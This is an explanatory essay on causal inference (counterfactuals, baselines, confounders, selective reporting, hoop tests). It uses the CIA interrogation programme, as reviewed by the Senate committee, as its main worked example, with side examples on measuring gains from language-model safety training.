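# Crediting an intervention with a gain when the earlier evidence is missing

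## What it takes to credit an intervention with a gain

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what an action caused. It applies whenever somebody changes a practice, sees a good result and credits the change, as when a doctor tries a new drug, an intelligence agency tries a new way of questioning prisoners, or a company tries a new way of training a language model. The good result is usually easy to show, but it is harder to establish how things stood before the change and how they would have gone without it.

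The *intervention* is the change credited with the gain, such as an interrogation technique or a round of training. The *outcome* is the measured result, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. The *baseline* is the same outcome under the same conditions, either before the intervention or without it.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, then sends it 100 of them, and it refuses 90. The developer can't calculate the gain from that score without knowing how many of the 100 the model refused before the training. If it refused none, the gain is 90 points. If it refused 50, the gain is 40, and if it refused 88, the gain is only 2. If it refused 95, the score fell by 5 points.

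### From a gain to an effect

Suppose the developer did measure the baseline, and it was 50. The gain of 40 points is now established, but other things may have changed in the same weeks. Perhaps a colleague put a filter in front of the model that blocks requests containing certain words. The filter would then be a *confounder*, something else that changed with the intervention and could explain the gain. Developers combine safeguards like this on purpose. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards. This is sensible protection, but it makes it harder to know which safeguard produced a gain.

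What the developer needs is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the same case without the intervention. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the idea a compact form, building on work by his fellow statistician Donald Rubin. Take a case u, an intervention t and an alternative c. Write Y_t(u) for the outcome if u gets t, and Y_c(u) for the outcome if u gets c. The effect of t on u is

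Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

and nobody can observe both terms, because u gets either t or c. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course: a teacher can test the child at the end of it, but cannot also test the same child after the same year on the old course.

The baseline can stand in for the missing term if two assumptions hold. The case must be stable, so that without the intervention it would have scored the same later as it did earlier, and the first measurement must not have altered it. Both assumptions are so plausible for a light switch that people don't notice making them, though Holland adds that anyone would hesitate if the light had been flicking on and off by itself. They are much less plausible for prisoners. A man may talk more on his tenth day in a cell than on his first whatever his interrogators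 do, and the first interview may well change what he says in the second.

The other way is a *comparison group*, a set of similar cases that did not receive the intervention and whose outcome serves as an estimate of the counterfactual. Everything then hangs on "similar". Holland shows what happens when the cases differ from the start. If the intervention has the same effect on every case, then, on average:

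observed difference = effect + (score the treated cases would have had untreated − score of the untreated cases)

Suppose a trained model refuses 90 requests and a different, untrained model refuses 50. If the trained model would have refused 70 without the training, perhaps because it had learned from tamer text, the training accounts for 20 of the 40 extra refusals and the other 20 are a head start. Assigning cases to the intervention at random brings the head start to zero on average. Developers can also copy a model and train only one of the copies, so that both start out the same. The rest of the process should be kept equal too. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of a small open model called OLMo 2 1B, the treated model and the control went through the later stages of training with the same settings, so a difference in those settings cannot explain a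 difference in the results.

Chance can also produce a gain. Cases picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to average when measured again, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Morton and Torgerson (2005) warn in *Regression to the mean* that people can mistake this shift for the effect of a treatment. A developer who retrains only the model versions with the worst refusal scores should expect those versions to improve somewhat on the next test even if the retraining does nothing, because part of a very bad score is often bad luck.

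### An interrogation programme and a training pipeline

The CIA ran its detention and interrogation programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. From 2002 its officers used coercive methods on some prisoners, including slamming them against a wall, keeping them awake for days, and waterboarding. The agency called these methods *enhanced interrogation techniques*, or EITs. The Justice Department approved the first ten on 1 August 2002, and the CIA last used the techniques on 8 November 2007. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the agency held at least 119 people and used the techniques on at least 39 of them. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairman, called their treatment torture. The committee rejected the CIA's claims that the techniques were effective, and the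 CIA disputed much of that verdict.

A language model is also trained in stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This produces a *base model*, which simply continues whatever text it receives. *Assistant training* then teaches the model to behave as an assistant, usually with example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and often with pairs of answers marked better and worse (preference optimisation). *Reinforcement learning* rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. *Safety training* is defined by its purpose, which is to make a model refuse harmful requests or behave honestly and within its instructions. Developers can pursue that purpose with examples, preferences or rewards, so safety training need not be a separate stage.

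The order of the stages also varies, as *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes open models, shows. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. For Apertus 1.5 8B, reinforcement learning came before preference optimisation, and a final alignment stage followed both. One line of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. "The gain from reinforcement learning" therefore has a different starting point in each case, and a reader has to ask which one the claimant used. This is easier to answer if the developer kept *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model at particular points in training. The developers of OLMo 3 released every stage and checkpoint along with the data (*Olmo 3*, 2025), so an outsider can go back and measure a baseline that the original team never reported,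 which is impossible with a prisoner.

### Four claims that sound alike

Defenders of an intervention can mean quite different things when they say that it worked.

People who credit an intervention with a result may mean that the result came after it. Showing this takes a reliable date for each. In a fact sheet on its interrogation programme, the CIA (2014) wrote that the prisoner Ammar al-Baluchi, "after undergoing EITs [enhanced interrogation techniques], was the first detainee to reveal" that Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti carried messages for Osama bin Laden after bin Laden left Afghanistan. Dates are worth checking first, because the claim fails if the disclosure came before the EITs. But the right order doesn't show that the EITs caused the disclosure, since everything else that had happened to al-Baluchi in custody by then also came before it.

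Or they may mean that the result came *from* someone, or something, that had undergone the intervention. Supporting that claim takes evidence tracing the result to its source and a dated record of what had happened to that source. Loose wording can hide a gap in that record. The same fact sheet credits valuable intelligence to a programme that included interrogations "of detainees on whom EITs were used", a description that also fits a man who gave up the information before anyone used a technique on him. At a press conference two days later, transcribed in CNN's *CIA Director Briefs Press about Torture Report* (2014), the agency's director, John Brennan, spoke of intelligence from individuals "who had been, at some point, subjected to EITs". That may be accurate, but it doesn't establish whether the individuals gave the intelligence before or after the techniques were used.

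To credit an intervention with a result is to claim that the result came *because of* the intervention, which requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, from a fair baseline or a comparison group. Brennan declined to make that claim, saying that the agency had "not concluded that it was the use of EITs" that drew out the useful information and that, in his view, the cause-and-effect relationship was unknowable. In its reply to the committee, the CIA (2013) had already separated the value of the information from the efficacy of the method that produced it, and had conceded that it never comprehensively analyzed the method's efficacy.

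No document will reveal what a single prisoner would have said in a different room, which is an instance of the fundamental problem of causal inference. But Holland cautions against concluding that nobody can learn anything relevant. Records of the same man's earlier answers bear on the question, and so do the answers of similar men under ordinary questioning. If the answer really were unknowable, any claim of credit would be unproven.

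The last claim is *necessity*, which means that the result would not have occurred without the intervention. Holland insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative. A "because of" claim needs to name only one alternative, such as ordinary questioning. Necessity means that no alternative would have produced the result, including other sources, other methods and simply waiting, so the evidence has to cover every route that was realistically open. A single counterexample refutes the claim. Suppose a developer claims that some skill requires supervised fine-tuning. If the OLMo 3 line that skipped supervised fine-tuning has the skill, the claim is false, even though fine-tuning may well have produced the skill in the other lines.

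A speaker can easily start with one of these claims and end up defending another. At the press conference, Siobhan Gorman of *The Wall Street Journal* recalled that the agency had defended the techniques as necessary because they obtained life-saving information that nothing else could, and she asked Brennan whether he agreed. He replied that very valuable intelligence had come from people subjected to the techniques, and that whether it could have been obtained without them was unknowable. He was defending a claim about where the information came from, rather than the claim of necessity she had asked about. In its written reply, the CIA made a somewhat stronger claim about the information, maintaining that the interrogations had produced "unique" intelligence, but it also disclaimed any suggestion that the techniques were the only way to get it.

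### How the earlier evidence goes missing

Testing any causal claim requires some record of how things stood without the intervention, and often none is available. The reason it is missing determines what a reader can still do about it.

Sometimes nobody collected the earlier evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that CIA officers usually began using the interrogation techniques as soon as a prisoner arrived in the agency's custody, which left no period of ordinary CIA questioning to compare with. There can be decent reasons for not running a test. Two senior CIA officers concluded that they could not assess the techniques' effectiveness without breaking federal rules on human experimentation. The evidence is still missing in such cases, though with a language model, a saved checkpoint from before the intervention may supply it. Where nothing can, the most anyone can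 offer is bounds, the lowest and highest effect that the available evidence allows. Much the same is true when evidence was collected and then destroyed, as with the interrogation videotapes that the CIA destroyed in 2005.

In other cases the author publishes the figures that favour a claim and omits others that exist. This is called *selective reporting*. A developer might test a model after every stage of training, for example, and publish only the last score. The committee made a comparable charge against the CIA, that its success stories omitted relevant intelligence from other sources. Omissions can be innocent, since reports have page limits and authors forget things. Whatever the reason, a reader can ask for the omitted figures, which isn't possible when the measurements were never taken.

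A published baseline can also be too low because of the conditions under which it was measured. This kind of gap is the easiest to miss, because both a "before" and an "after" figure have been reported. A base model, for example, has only learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question in a chat layout with more questions, which a grader will mark as a failure. The same model may answer correctly if it is first shown a few worked examples. Using its score on the bare question as the baseline would then credit later training with an ability that was partly there already. The same problem can arise in judging coercive interrogation. The CIA agreed that at the outset it had no cadre of trained interrogators, particularly ones with adequate language skills. It wrote that its interrogators later became more knowledgeable and found it easier to use one prisoner's information to get more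 from another. A poor yield from ordinary questioning in the early months would therefore be weak evidence of what skilled questioners could have obtained without coercion.

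## Dating the evidence in the CIA interrogation programme

An intervention cannot be credited with a result that came before it. The first step is therefore to record the date the intervention started and the date each piece of evidence appeared, then exclude any evidence that predates the intervention.

In an interrogation, the date that matters is the day the prisoner spoke. A report of what he said may go out weeks later, and an official may cite it in a speech years after that. Anyone who dates the information by the report or the speech can mistakenly place it after the intervention began.

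### What Abu Zubaydah had said by August 2002

Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first detainee, talked for months before the agency used its approved techniques on him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reconstructed those months from the agency's cables.

The CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah after his capture on 28 March 2002. Arabic-speaking FBI agents questioned him first, at a secret CIA site, and he told them he wanted to cooperate. His health collapsed that evening. In hospital, with a breathing tube in his throat, he kept answering questions using an alphabet chart. On 10 April, in intensive care, he told the FBI agents that a man known as "Mukhtar" had masterminded the 9/11 attacks, and he identified a photograph of Khalid Shaykh Mohammad as Mukhtar. The CIA later called this information "vital", but the Senate Intelligence Committee found that it only corroborated what was already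 in the agency's databases.

On 15 April the CIA sedated him and moved him back to the site. His new cell was white and windowless, with halogen lights pointing into it. His guards played loud music or noise and typically kept him naked and short of sleep. On the evening of 20 April, just after his questioners confronted him with emails indicating that he had sent two men on to Mohammad, he told the FBI agents that the pair had come to him with a plan to explode a uranium-based device in the United States. He thought the plan unworkable and didn't know the men's real names, but he described them.

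The CIA continued questioning Abu Zubaydah through May and into June. From 18 June it kept him in isolation for 47 days without questioning him, while his interrogators went away, partly to take time off. They began using the newly approved techniques on 4 August and continued almost around the clock until 23 August. He spent 266 hours of those 20 days in a coffin-sized box, and his interrogators applied the waterboard at least 83 times that month. They last used any of the techniques on him on 30 August.

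If the intervention began on 4 August, neither disclosure can be credited to it. Abu Zubaydah had identified "Mukhtar" almost four months before that date and described the two men with the bomb plan about three and a half months before it.

The committee's vice-chairman, Saxby Chambliss, and five other senators rejected much of its study. In *Minority Views*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues (2014) did not defend the claim that Abu Zubaydah had identified Mohammad after the techniques began, but argued that it had never been prominent. They attributed one instance to a Justice Department mistake in a legal opinion and the other to erroneous briefing notes, which the CIA's director may or may not have used with the president in November 2007. They also argued that the identification had mattered a great deal to investigators. That may well be true, but however valuable the disclosure was, Abu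 Zubaydah made it on 10 April, too early for it to be credited to the techniques.

### The arrest of Jose Padilla

Jose Padilla, an American citizen, was one of the two men with the bomb plan, and the CIA used his case as one of its main examples to argue that the techniques worked. The committee found inaccurate versions of the claim in 17 of 20 documents that the agency prepared for policymakers and the Justice Department between July 2003 and March 2009. In a March 2005 briefing for Vice President Dick Cheney, for example, the CIA listed the "Dirty Bomb Plot" among the plots the techniques had enabled it to disrupt, and named Abu Zubaydah as the source.

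The committee's chronology of the case runs as follows:

- 4 April 2002: Pakistani officials briefly detain Padilla.
- 11 April: they give the CIA his name, his date of birth and a copy of his passport.
- 12 April: by this date they have also told the CIA that they are worried about possible terrorist activity, and CIA officers have asked headquarters to search for more on him.
- 20 April: Abu Zubaydah describes the two men to the FBI.
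- 8 May: Padilla flies to the United States, and the FBI takes him into custody.
- 4 August: the CIA begins using the approved techniques on Abu Zubaydah.

The dates alone are enough to reject the claim, because the arrest came almost three months before the techniques that supposedly led to it. Some people inside the CIA had noticed this. In February 2004 a senior analyst, commenting on a draft report by the agency's inspector general, wrote that the dirty bomb plot "was prior to enhanced". The agency kept making the claim for another five years.

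Abu Zubaydah's description seems to have helped. Nobody had acted on the request of 12 April. Within two hours of his account being circulated, CIA officers had pointed out how well it matched the Pakistani information, and a travel alert for Padilla followed. The agency told the committee that it had first taken the Pakistani report to be a routine one about an illegal traveller. If so, his description turned that report into a lead, and the credit belongs to whatever made him talk in April.

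The outcome also needs checking, since a claimant can exaggerate it as easily as the intervention's role in it. Padilla and his associate had found their bomb design in a satirical article, which told readers to enrich uranium by swinging it in a bucket around their heads for 45 minutes. The CIA later acknowledged that it had "concluded early on" that this plot was never viable. Mohammad didn't believe in it either, and had given Padilla money and told him to blow up apartment buildings with natural gas instead. The committee reported that intelligence officials judged that plan infeasible too. Padilla may have been dangerous, but "plot disrupted" overstated what anyone had prevented.

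### A test that a true claim must pass

Social scientists call this sort of check a *hoop test* when they use process tracing, a method of explaining a single case by piecing together its evidence. A claim must pass the test to remain under consideration, but a false claim can pass it too.

A little probability shows why passing is worth so much less than failing. The rule for updating a belief on new evidence is

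odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a reader thinks a claim that the techniques produced a disclosure is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the claim is true, the disclosure must have come after the techniques started, so the probability of that order is 1. If the claim is false, the disclosure may still have come afterwards for some other reason, and this example assumes a probability of 0.8. Learning that the disclosure came afterwards then raises the odds to 1.25 to 1, and the reader's confidence from 50 per cent to about 56. Learning that it came first reduces the odds to zero, provided the dates are right, because the techniques could not have produced a disclosure made before they started.

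A disclosure made after the techniques began is weaker evidence that they worked if the prisoner had been questioned little before then. CIA officers usually began using the techniques when a prisoner arrived, so nearly everything he told them came afterwards, whatever made him say it. The timing is useful evidence only for someone like Abu Zubaydah, whom agents had questioned for weeks beforehand.

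The dates do fit one claim about Abu Zubaydah. On 20 August 2002, in the middle of his harshest treatment, he explained how he would find certain al-Qaeda associates in Karachi. According to the minority account by Chambliss and colleagues, this led the Pakistani authorities to intensify their efforts, and they captured Ramzi bin al-Shibh, an al-Qaeda operative, in raids on 10 and 11 September. The committee reviewed the CIA's records and found no connection between Abu Zubaydah's reporting on bin al-Shibh and the capture. It added that he had already given the FBI similar information about bin al-Shibh. The remaining question is whether the people who planned the raids were acting on what he said on 20 August. A cable linking his information to the addresses they searched would be good evidence that they were.

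### Counting reports before and after

Dating individual disclosures doesn't rule out the possibility that the techniques made him far more productive, even if he had given up a few important things early. The committee tested this by counting the intelligence reports that the CIA issued from his interrogations.

| Period in 2002 | What the CIA was doing | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| April | FBI and CIA questioning, in hospital until 15 April, then at the site with little sleep | 39 |
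| May | Questioning focused on threats, with sensory deprivation | 56 |
| June | Questioning, then isolation from 18 June | 37 |
| July | Isolation without questioning | no figure given |
| August and September | Approved techniques from 4 to 30 August, further detention afterwards | 91 |

There were 95 reports from April and May and 91 from August and September. The second period was a little shorter because nobody spoke to him until 4 August, so the rate was practically the same in both, at about 1.6 reports a day. The committee also found that the kind of information hardly changed. Before, during and after August, he talked about al-Qaeda's activities, plans, leadership, training and tactics.

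These figures make it harder to argue that the techniques made him more forthcoming. They don't prove that the techniques had no effect, because a prisoner who has already talked for two months may have less left to tell. If his output would otherwise have fallen, keeping it level would be a gain. The figures also combine August, when the CIA was using the techniques, with September, when it had stopped.

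A count of reports is also a weak outcome measure. It counts reports by the date the CIA issued them, which may be some time after the prisoner spoke. The agency issued 37 in June, although nobody questioned the prisoner after the 17th. Each report also counts as one, whether it identifies the planner of an attack or records that a prisoner recognised nobody. In a note on its method, the committee explained that CIA officers might show one photograph to every prisoner at a site and issue a report even if none knew the face. Between January and April 2006, the CIA used information from a prisoner known as Hambali in three reports. Two recorded that he had failed to recognise men held at Guantanamo Bay, and the other that he knew of no plans to attack a sporting event. For this reason, the committee's summary relies on reports that drew on a single prisoner. This excludes reports on photographs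 shown to everyone at a site, but the count still doesn't measure importance.

The number of reports also depends on what the interrogators ask. In August, the two CIA contractors who ran Abu Zubaydah's interrogation had instructions to pursue only the subject of attacks on the United States, and he turned out to have nothing new on it. Broader questioning might have produced more reports, however he was treated.

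The committee observed that seven of the 39 prisoners subjected to the techniques produced no intelligence. Chambliss and colleagues, in the minority, replied that 82 per cent of the 39 had therefore produced some, against 57.5 per cent of the prisoners who were spared. They did not show that the two groups were alike. The CIA justified the techniques as a way to reach prisoners who were withholding information, and men chosen for that reason might well have produced more reports under ordinary questioning too. Chambliss and colleagues then said that intelligence should be judged by its value rather than its amount, and conceded that such percentages give no real insight into the quality of what the prisoners said.

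### A false baseline and a second definition of success

The techniques looked so effective partly because the CIA described the period before them as a failure, although Abu Zubaydah's output was much the same before and after. CIA officials maintained, in public and in classified settings, that he "stopped all cooperation" in June 2002 under established US interrogation methods, and that this had forced the agency to develop new ones.

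The committee found no support for this in the CIA's records. He had been providing information until the isolation began, when his interrogators stopped questioning him. Those 47 days are not a valid baseline, because any treatment that included questioning him again would have shown an improvement.

CIA officers called him uncooperative because they believed he knew about the next attack on the United States and about al-Qaeda operatives already in the country, and he had told them about neither. He never did, in August or later, and CIA officers eventually concluded that he didn't know, which means that he could not have met their test of cooperation even by cooperating fully.

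The same mistaken belief shaped what counted as success. CIA headquarters told the Justice Department that harsher techniques were needed to make Abu Zubaydah give up threat information he was withholding. His interrogators described a different aim in a cable quoted in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Interrogation of Abu Zubaydah* (2014), an extract from the study. They sought "a high degree of confidence" that he was holding nothing back. By the end of August he had supplied no information about a coming attack or about operatives in the United States, so the techniques had failed to achieve the aim that headquarters had used to get approval. The interrogators judged the operation by their own aim, called it a success, and recommended it as a template for other important prisoners.

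Together, the two aims let the techniques count as a success whether or not the prisoner reveals a plot. If he reveals nothing, that is taken to confirm that he had nothing to reveal. Confirming that a prisoner has no more to say can be a sensible goal, but showing that a method achieves it would require evidence that prisoners with a secret behave differently under it from prisoners without one, and both might deny everything.

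On 10 August the interrogators reported that Abu Zubaydah was "highly unlikely" to have the information they wanted, but headquarters was not convinced and told them to continue. In October, headquarters prepared a briefing for the president which stated that he was still withholding significant threat information. The same briefing said he had become more cooperative in early August, probably in the hope of better living conditions, and did not mention the interrogation techniques.

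### Whether the techniques really began in April

All of this assumes that the intervention began on 4 August, which the CIA's defenders dispute. In a reply quoted by the committee, the agency defended its claim about Padilla as accurate because Abu Zubaydah had described the two men in the bomb plot "after having been subjected to sleep deprivation". The CIA classed sleep deprivation as an enhanced technique once the programme was officially under way.

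Chambliss and colleagues calculated that between 15 and 21 April his captors deprived him of sleep for 126.5 hours out of 136, and that the other 9.5 hours were short breaks from 19 April onwards. They also listed nudity, a liquid diet and sensory deprivation, and noted that the Justice Department later authorised nudity, dietary manipulation and long sleep deprivation as enhanced techniques. In their view, everything he said after leaving hospital on 15 April came during or after the intervention.

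The committee did not deny that he had gone without sleep, but it replied that interrogators in April had kept him awake by questioning him almost continuously, with what one cable called "cat naps", whereas in August they also put him in stress positions. It added that by the time he described the two men, the CIA had stopped the sleep deprivation because he seemed unable to concentrate, and had let him sleep for a while. The FBI agents covered him with a towel before they spoke to him. One of them, Ali Soufan, testified that the information came after they had gone back to a more traditional approach.

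The minority has a fair point. Keeping a naked prisoner awake for most of a week is coercion, whatever anyone called it at the time, and it would be odd to count those days as ordinary questioning. A reader can rerun the test with 15 April as the starting date to see what changes.

The description of the bomb pair now passes the test. The identification of "Mukhtar" on 10 April still fails, and so does the discovery of Padilla's name, which the Pakistanis had supplied by 11 April. But passing the test doesn't show what made Abu Zubaydah talk on 20 April. He was short of sleep, but he had also just had some rest, had seen the incriminating emails, and was talking to agents who had nursed him in hospital. These all came together, and any of them could have been the cause.

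The earlier date also removes the baseline. Only the period from 28 March to 15 April would count as "before", and he spent most of it in hospital, unable to speak for part of the time. The 95 reports from April and May would no longer represent ordinary questioning. Comparing them with the 91 from August and September would mean comparing lighter coercion with much heavier coercion. The result would suggest that the waterboard and the confinement boxes added little to the number of reports, but it would not show what effect the sleep deprivation had.

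The CIA justified the August techniques by claiming that established methods had stopped working in June. But if the enhanced techniques began in April, then by the agency's own account the detainee stopped cooperating while they were in use or soon afterwards. The agency has to use the same start date for the success and the failure. If it counts April as ordinary questioning, the bomb pair came too early to be credited to the enhanced techniques. If it counts April as part of the intervention, the breakdown it reported in June is a failure of the intervention.

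Deciding what counts as the intervention before looking at the results avoids such arguments. The CIA's wording is some guide to what it meant at the time. Its 2005 briefing for Cheney credited "DOJ-authorized enhanced interrogation techniques", and the Department of Justice had authorised no such techniques as of April 2002.

### Twenty claimed successes

Abu Zubaydah's case supplied only some of the CIA's examples. The committee reviewed 20 of the successes that the CIA most often and prominently credited to the techniques, and found every claim wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases, the success had no connection to anything prisoners said during or after the techniques. In the others, the CIA claimed that the techniques had produced information it could not have obtained elsewhere, but either the prisoner had provided it before the techniques began or the government already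 had it from another source.

Dates are enough to show which disclosures came too early to be credited to the programme. In 2003, for instance, a senior officer at the CIA's Counterterrorism Center told the inspector general that information from a prisoner named Majid Khan had led to the arrest of Iyman Faris, but Khan provided that information before he was in CIA custody.

A technique could cause a prisoner to give true information that the government already had, so the charge in such cases is that the information was not unique. Chambliss and colleagues complained that the committee excluded this corroboration even where a prisoner had clarified or explained what the earlier intelligence meant. The complaint is reasonable as a criticism of how to measure the programme's overall usefulness, because analysts need confirmation. But the CIA had told the Justice Department that the intelligence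 was "otherwise unavailable", and corroboration cannot support that claim.

The minority senators reviewed 17 of the 20 cases themselves. They acknowledged that the CIA had made some inaccurate claims but thought many of the committee's own statements were wrong. They particularly criticised phrases such as "played no role", which a single counterexample can refute. The Karachi raids are the sort of counterexample they had in mind. The committee would have been safer writing that it had found no evidence of a role in that case.

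The CIA assigned its own team to review the same 20 cases and reached a much more favourable verdict. It judged that it had represented 11 of them accurately. Of the other nine, it concluded that it had been imprecise about four, made isolated errors in four and mischaracterised one.

The two sides disagree partly because they were judging different things. In its reply, the CIA defended the intelligence that came out of the "overall detention and interrogation program", which includes everything a prisoner said under ordinary questioning. For example, it described its language about Padilla as imprecise but still considered the case a good illustration of the detainee programme's value. The case can illustrate that value even if the original claim, which credited the interrogation techniques, is false.

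Neither verdict shows how the techniques performed on average. The committee chose its 20 cases because the CIA had relied on them, so it tested the agency's best-known evidence. There may have been useful disclosures that nobody publicised, but it would be strange for an agency defending a controversial programme to leave its best examples out of its briefings year after year.

Both the CIA and the minority objected that the committee had interviewed nobody. It held no interviews because potential witnesses at the CIA were in legal jeopardy, and the agency would not compel them to appear. The attorney general had widened a criminal investigation in August 2009 to cover the interrogation of certain prisoners. Chambliss and colleagues pointed out that the investigation closed on 30 August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved its study, and argued that it should have held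 interviews in that time. The committee relied instead on more than six million pages of CIA material, including the inspector general's interviews with many of the officials concerned.

How much the lack of interviews matters depends on the claim. If a cable from April 2002 records a disclosure, an interview in 2012 could not have shown that the prisoner first made it in August. Earlier interviews had helped to spread the errors. Three reviews in 2004 and 2005 relied on statements and documents from CIA staff, and the committee found no sign that any reviewer had checked whether a prisoner gave the information before or after the techniques began. Interviews would have been more useful in cases like the Karachi raids, where the dates fit the claim and somebody may remember why the Pakistani authorities chose those houses.

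## Asking whether the result would have come anyway

Dates can rule out an intervention as the cause of a result, but they can't show that it was necessary. After the CIA's interrogation techniques begin, a prisoner may reveal something that another source has already supplied, or would have supplied a month later. The CIA's claim that its techniques produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence was therefore a claim that they were necessary. A reader can test this by writing down exactly what the result was, listing the other ways it could realistically have been obtained, and checking whether any of them had already produced it or probably would have done so in time.

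The hunt for Osama bin Laden is a good case to practise on because both sides have arguments. American forces killed him in May 2011 in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA had found the house by tracking bin Laden's courier, Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti. Two days after the raid, the agency's director, Leon Panetta, told senators that the "tipoff" on the couriers had clearly come from interviews with detainees.

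### What the CIA already had on the courier

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, no prisoner in CIA custody said anything about al-Kuwaiti until 2003. By then the agency already knew a fair amount about him. By 1 January 2002, American intelligence was collecting information on a phone number linked to him. In March the same number turned up in Abu Zubaydah's address book, beside the name "Abu Ahmad K.", and in April someone using it was in contact with bin Laden's family. By late August the CIA was also tracking his email.

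Prisoners held by other governments gave more information about al-Kuwaiti. By October 2002, four of them had connected him with Khalid Shaykh Mohammad, the planner of the 9/11 attacks. A prisoner known as Riyadh the Facilitator reported in June 2002 that al-Kuwaiti "traveled frequently" to meet bin Laden, and another, Abu Zubair al-Ha'ili, called him one of bin Laden's few close associates. In 2011 a CIA officer told the senators that Riyadh was one of the early detainees who had pointed to al-Kuwaiti, and that these men had been in the agency's programme and had undergone some form of enhanced interrogation. But Riyadh entered CIA custody only in January 2004, a year and a half after he gave the information, and the agency's records indicate that it never used the techniques on him.

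In its reply, the CIA argued that this material could not single out al-Kuwaiti. Al-Ha'ili's description fitted many men. The agency believed Riyadh was talking about a meeting before September 2001, when plenty of al-Qaeda members could see bin Laden. Al-Kuwaiti stopped using the phone number and email address in 2002, and nobody ever linked the number to any of bin Laden's known hiding places. The CIA said it learned from its own detainees that al-Kuwaiti was still delivering bin Laden's messages from mid-2002, when hardly anyone else had contact with him. The agency then went back over its earlier reports with that in mind.

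This is a reasonable objection. Anyone who knows the outcome can find the right name in an old file, but the analysts of 2002 had many names and no way to tell which one mattered. Information is available in a useful sense only if somebody could have recognised it as a lead. The Pakistani report on Jose Padilla could not be recognised as one until analysts had Abu Zubaydah's description.

Still, some of the early material was more useful than the CIA's reply suggests. The agency had kept recordings of al-Kuwaiti's voice from the phone he abandoned. In 2009 analysts compared them with newer intercepts of a speaker in a particular part of Pakistan and concluded that he was probably al-Kuwaiti. The following year they tracked him to the compound.

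Al-Kuwaiti's real name also came partly from old files. A CIA report of November 2007 attributed the "breakthrough" in identifying him to a review of what a prisoner held by a foreign government had said in 2002. The CIA points out that the prisoner who first supplied part of the name also said al-Kuwaiti was dead, having confused him with a brother, and that the agency needed intercepts, a clandestine source and other detainees to correct the mistake. Detainees therefore did help, but this doesn't show whether their help depended on the techniques.

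### Hassan Ghul's two sets of answers

Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda facilitator captured in Iraqi Kurdistan in January 2004, gave the most accurate account of al-Kuwaiti of any CIA detainee. He is also one of the few whose statements before and after the techniques can be compared, because CIA officers questioned him at one site before sending him to another to undergo them.

The agency issued 21 intelligence reports from those first sessions. One officer later said that Ghul "sang like a tweetie bird". When asked where bin Laden was, Ghul said it was well known that bin Laden was always with al-Kuwaiti, whom he called bin Laden's "closest assistant". He guessed that al-Kuwaiti took care of all of bin Laden's needs, including getting messages to Abu Faraj al-Libi, a senior al-Qaeda figure. He also guessed that bin Laden was living in a house with a family somewhere in Pakistan, with one or two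 guards. This was a fairly good description of what the Americans found seven years later.

The CIA then moved him to the second site, where interrogators stripped him and stood him against a wall for 40 minutes with his hands above his head. They immediately asked headquarters for permission to use the enhanced techniques, noting that he had offered nothing new during that time and seemed "somewhat arrogant". Headquarters agreed the same day. During sleep deprivation and stress positions, he hallucinated and developed an irregular heartbeat, according to *The CIA's Claims and What the Committee Found*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's summary of the Senate study.

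The CIA maintains that the techniques improved Ghul's information, because he had speculated before them and afterwards stated that al-Kuwaiti had passed a particular letter from bin Laden to Abu Faraj in late 2003 and had "disappeared" from Karachi in 2002. The committee found nothing of substance in these additions, and noted that the agency's own documents also described what he said during and after the techniques as speculative. The committee also seems to date his remark about a message in late 2003 to the earlier sessions. But even if the CIA is right about the order, the gain was some extra detail about a man Ghul had already named as bin Laden's constant companion before the techniques were used.

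The agency has a better case on Shkai, a town in Pakistan's tribal areas where al-Qaeda had a base. Before the techniques, Ghul gave general information about the town. Afterwards he gave much more detail, pointing out particular buildings, including one he called the "Bachelor House", and describing the group's plans for evacuating them. But he pointed out the buildings in a meeting with the CIA's subject experts, and before the techniques the interrogators had judged him not yet cooperative enough to meet them. The meeting is therefore a confounder. A man who talked freely from the start might have shown the experts the same buildings if he had met them in the first week.

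### A count that hid the order

The day after Panetta and his colleagues briefed the senators, the CIA sent the committee a chart of 12 detainees who had linked al-Kuwaiti to bin Laden. It listed all 12 as CIA prisoners and nine as having been subjected to the techniques.

The committee checked the nine against the cables and found that five had talked about al-Kuwaiti before undergoing the techniques. The other four were Mohammad, Khallad bin Attash, Abu Faraj and Abu Zubaydah. CIA officers judged that the first three had deliberately misled them, and described what Abu Zubaydah offered in August 2005 as speculative. So none of the nine out of 12 clearly gave accurate, important information about al-Kuwaiti only after undergoing the techniques.

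The CIA learned something even from prisoners' lies. Mohammad, whom it had waterboarded at least 183 times, claimed that al-Kuwaiti had left al-Qaeda in 2002, and Abu Faraj swore he had never heard of al-Kuwaiti. Analysts correctly suspected that both men were protecting somebody important. But the denials were revealing only because other people had contradicted them. Crediting the techniques with this insight would mean assuming that they made the two men lie, and a loyal prisoner might tell the same lie under ordinary questioning.

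The most promising example is Ammar al-Baluchi, whom the CIA describes as the first detainee to reveal that al-Kuwaiti was bin Laden's courier. Al-Baluchi had already cooperated with his Pakistani captors and told them something about al-Kuwaiti before the CIA took custody of him in May 2003. The CIA used the techniques on him from 17 to 20 May. On 19 May he admitted making things up the day before, and said that a brother of al-Kuwaiti's would take over as courier. In June he mentioned rumours that al-Kuwaiti himself was a courier, but he withdrew this the following January.

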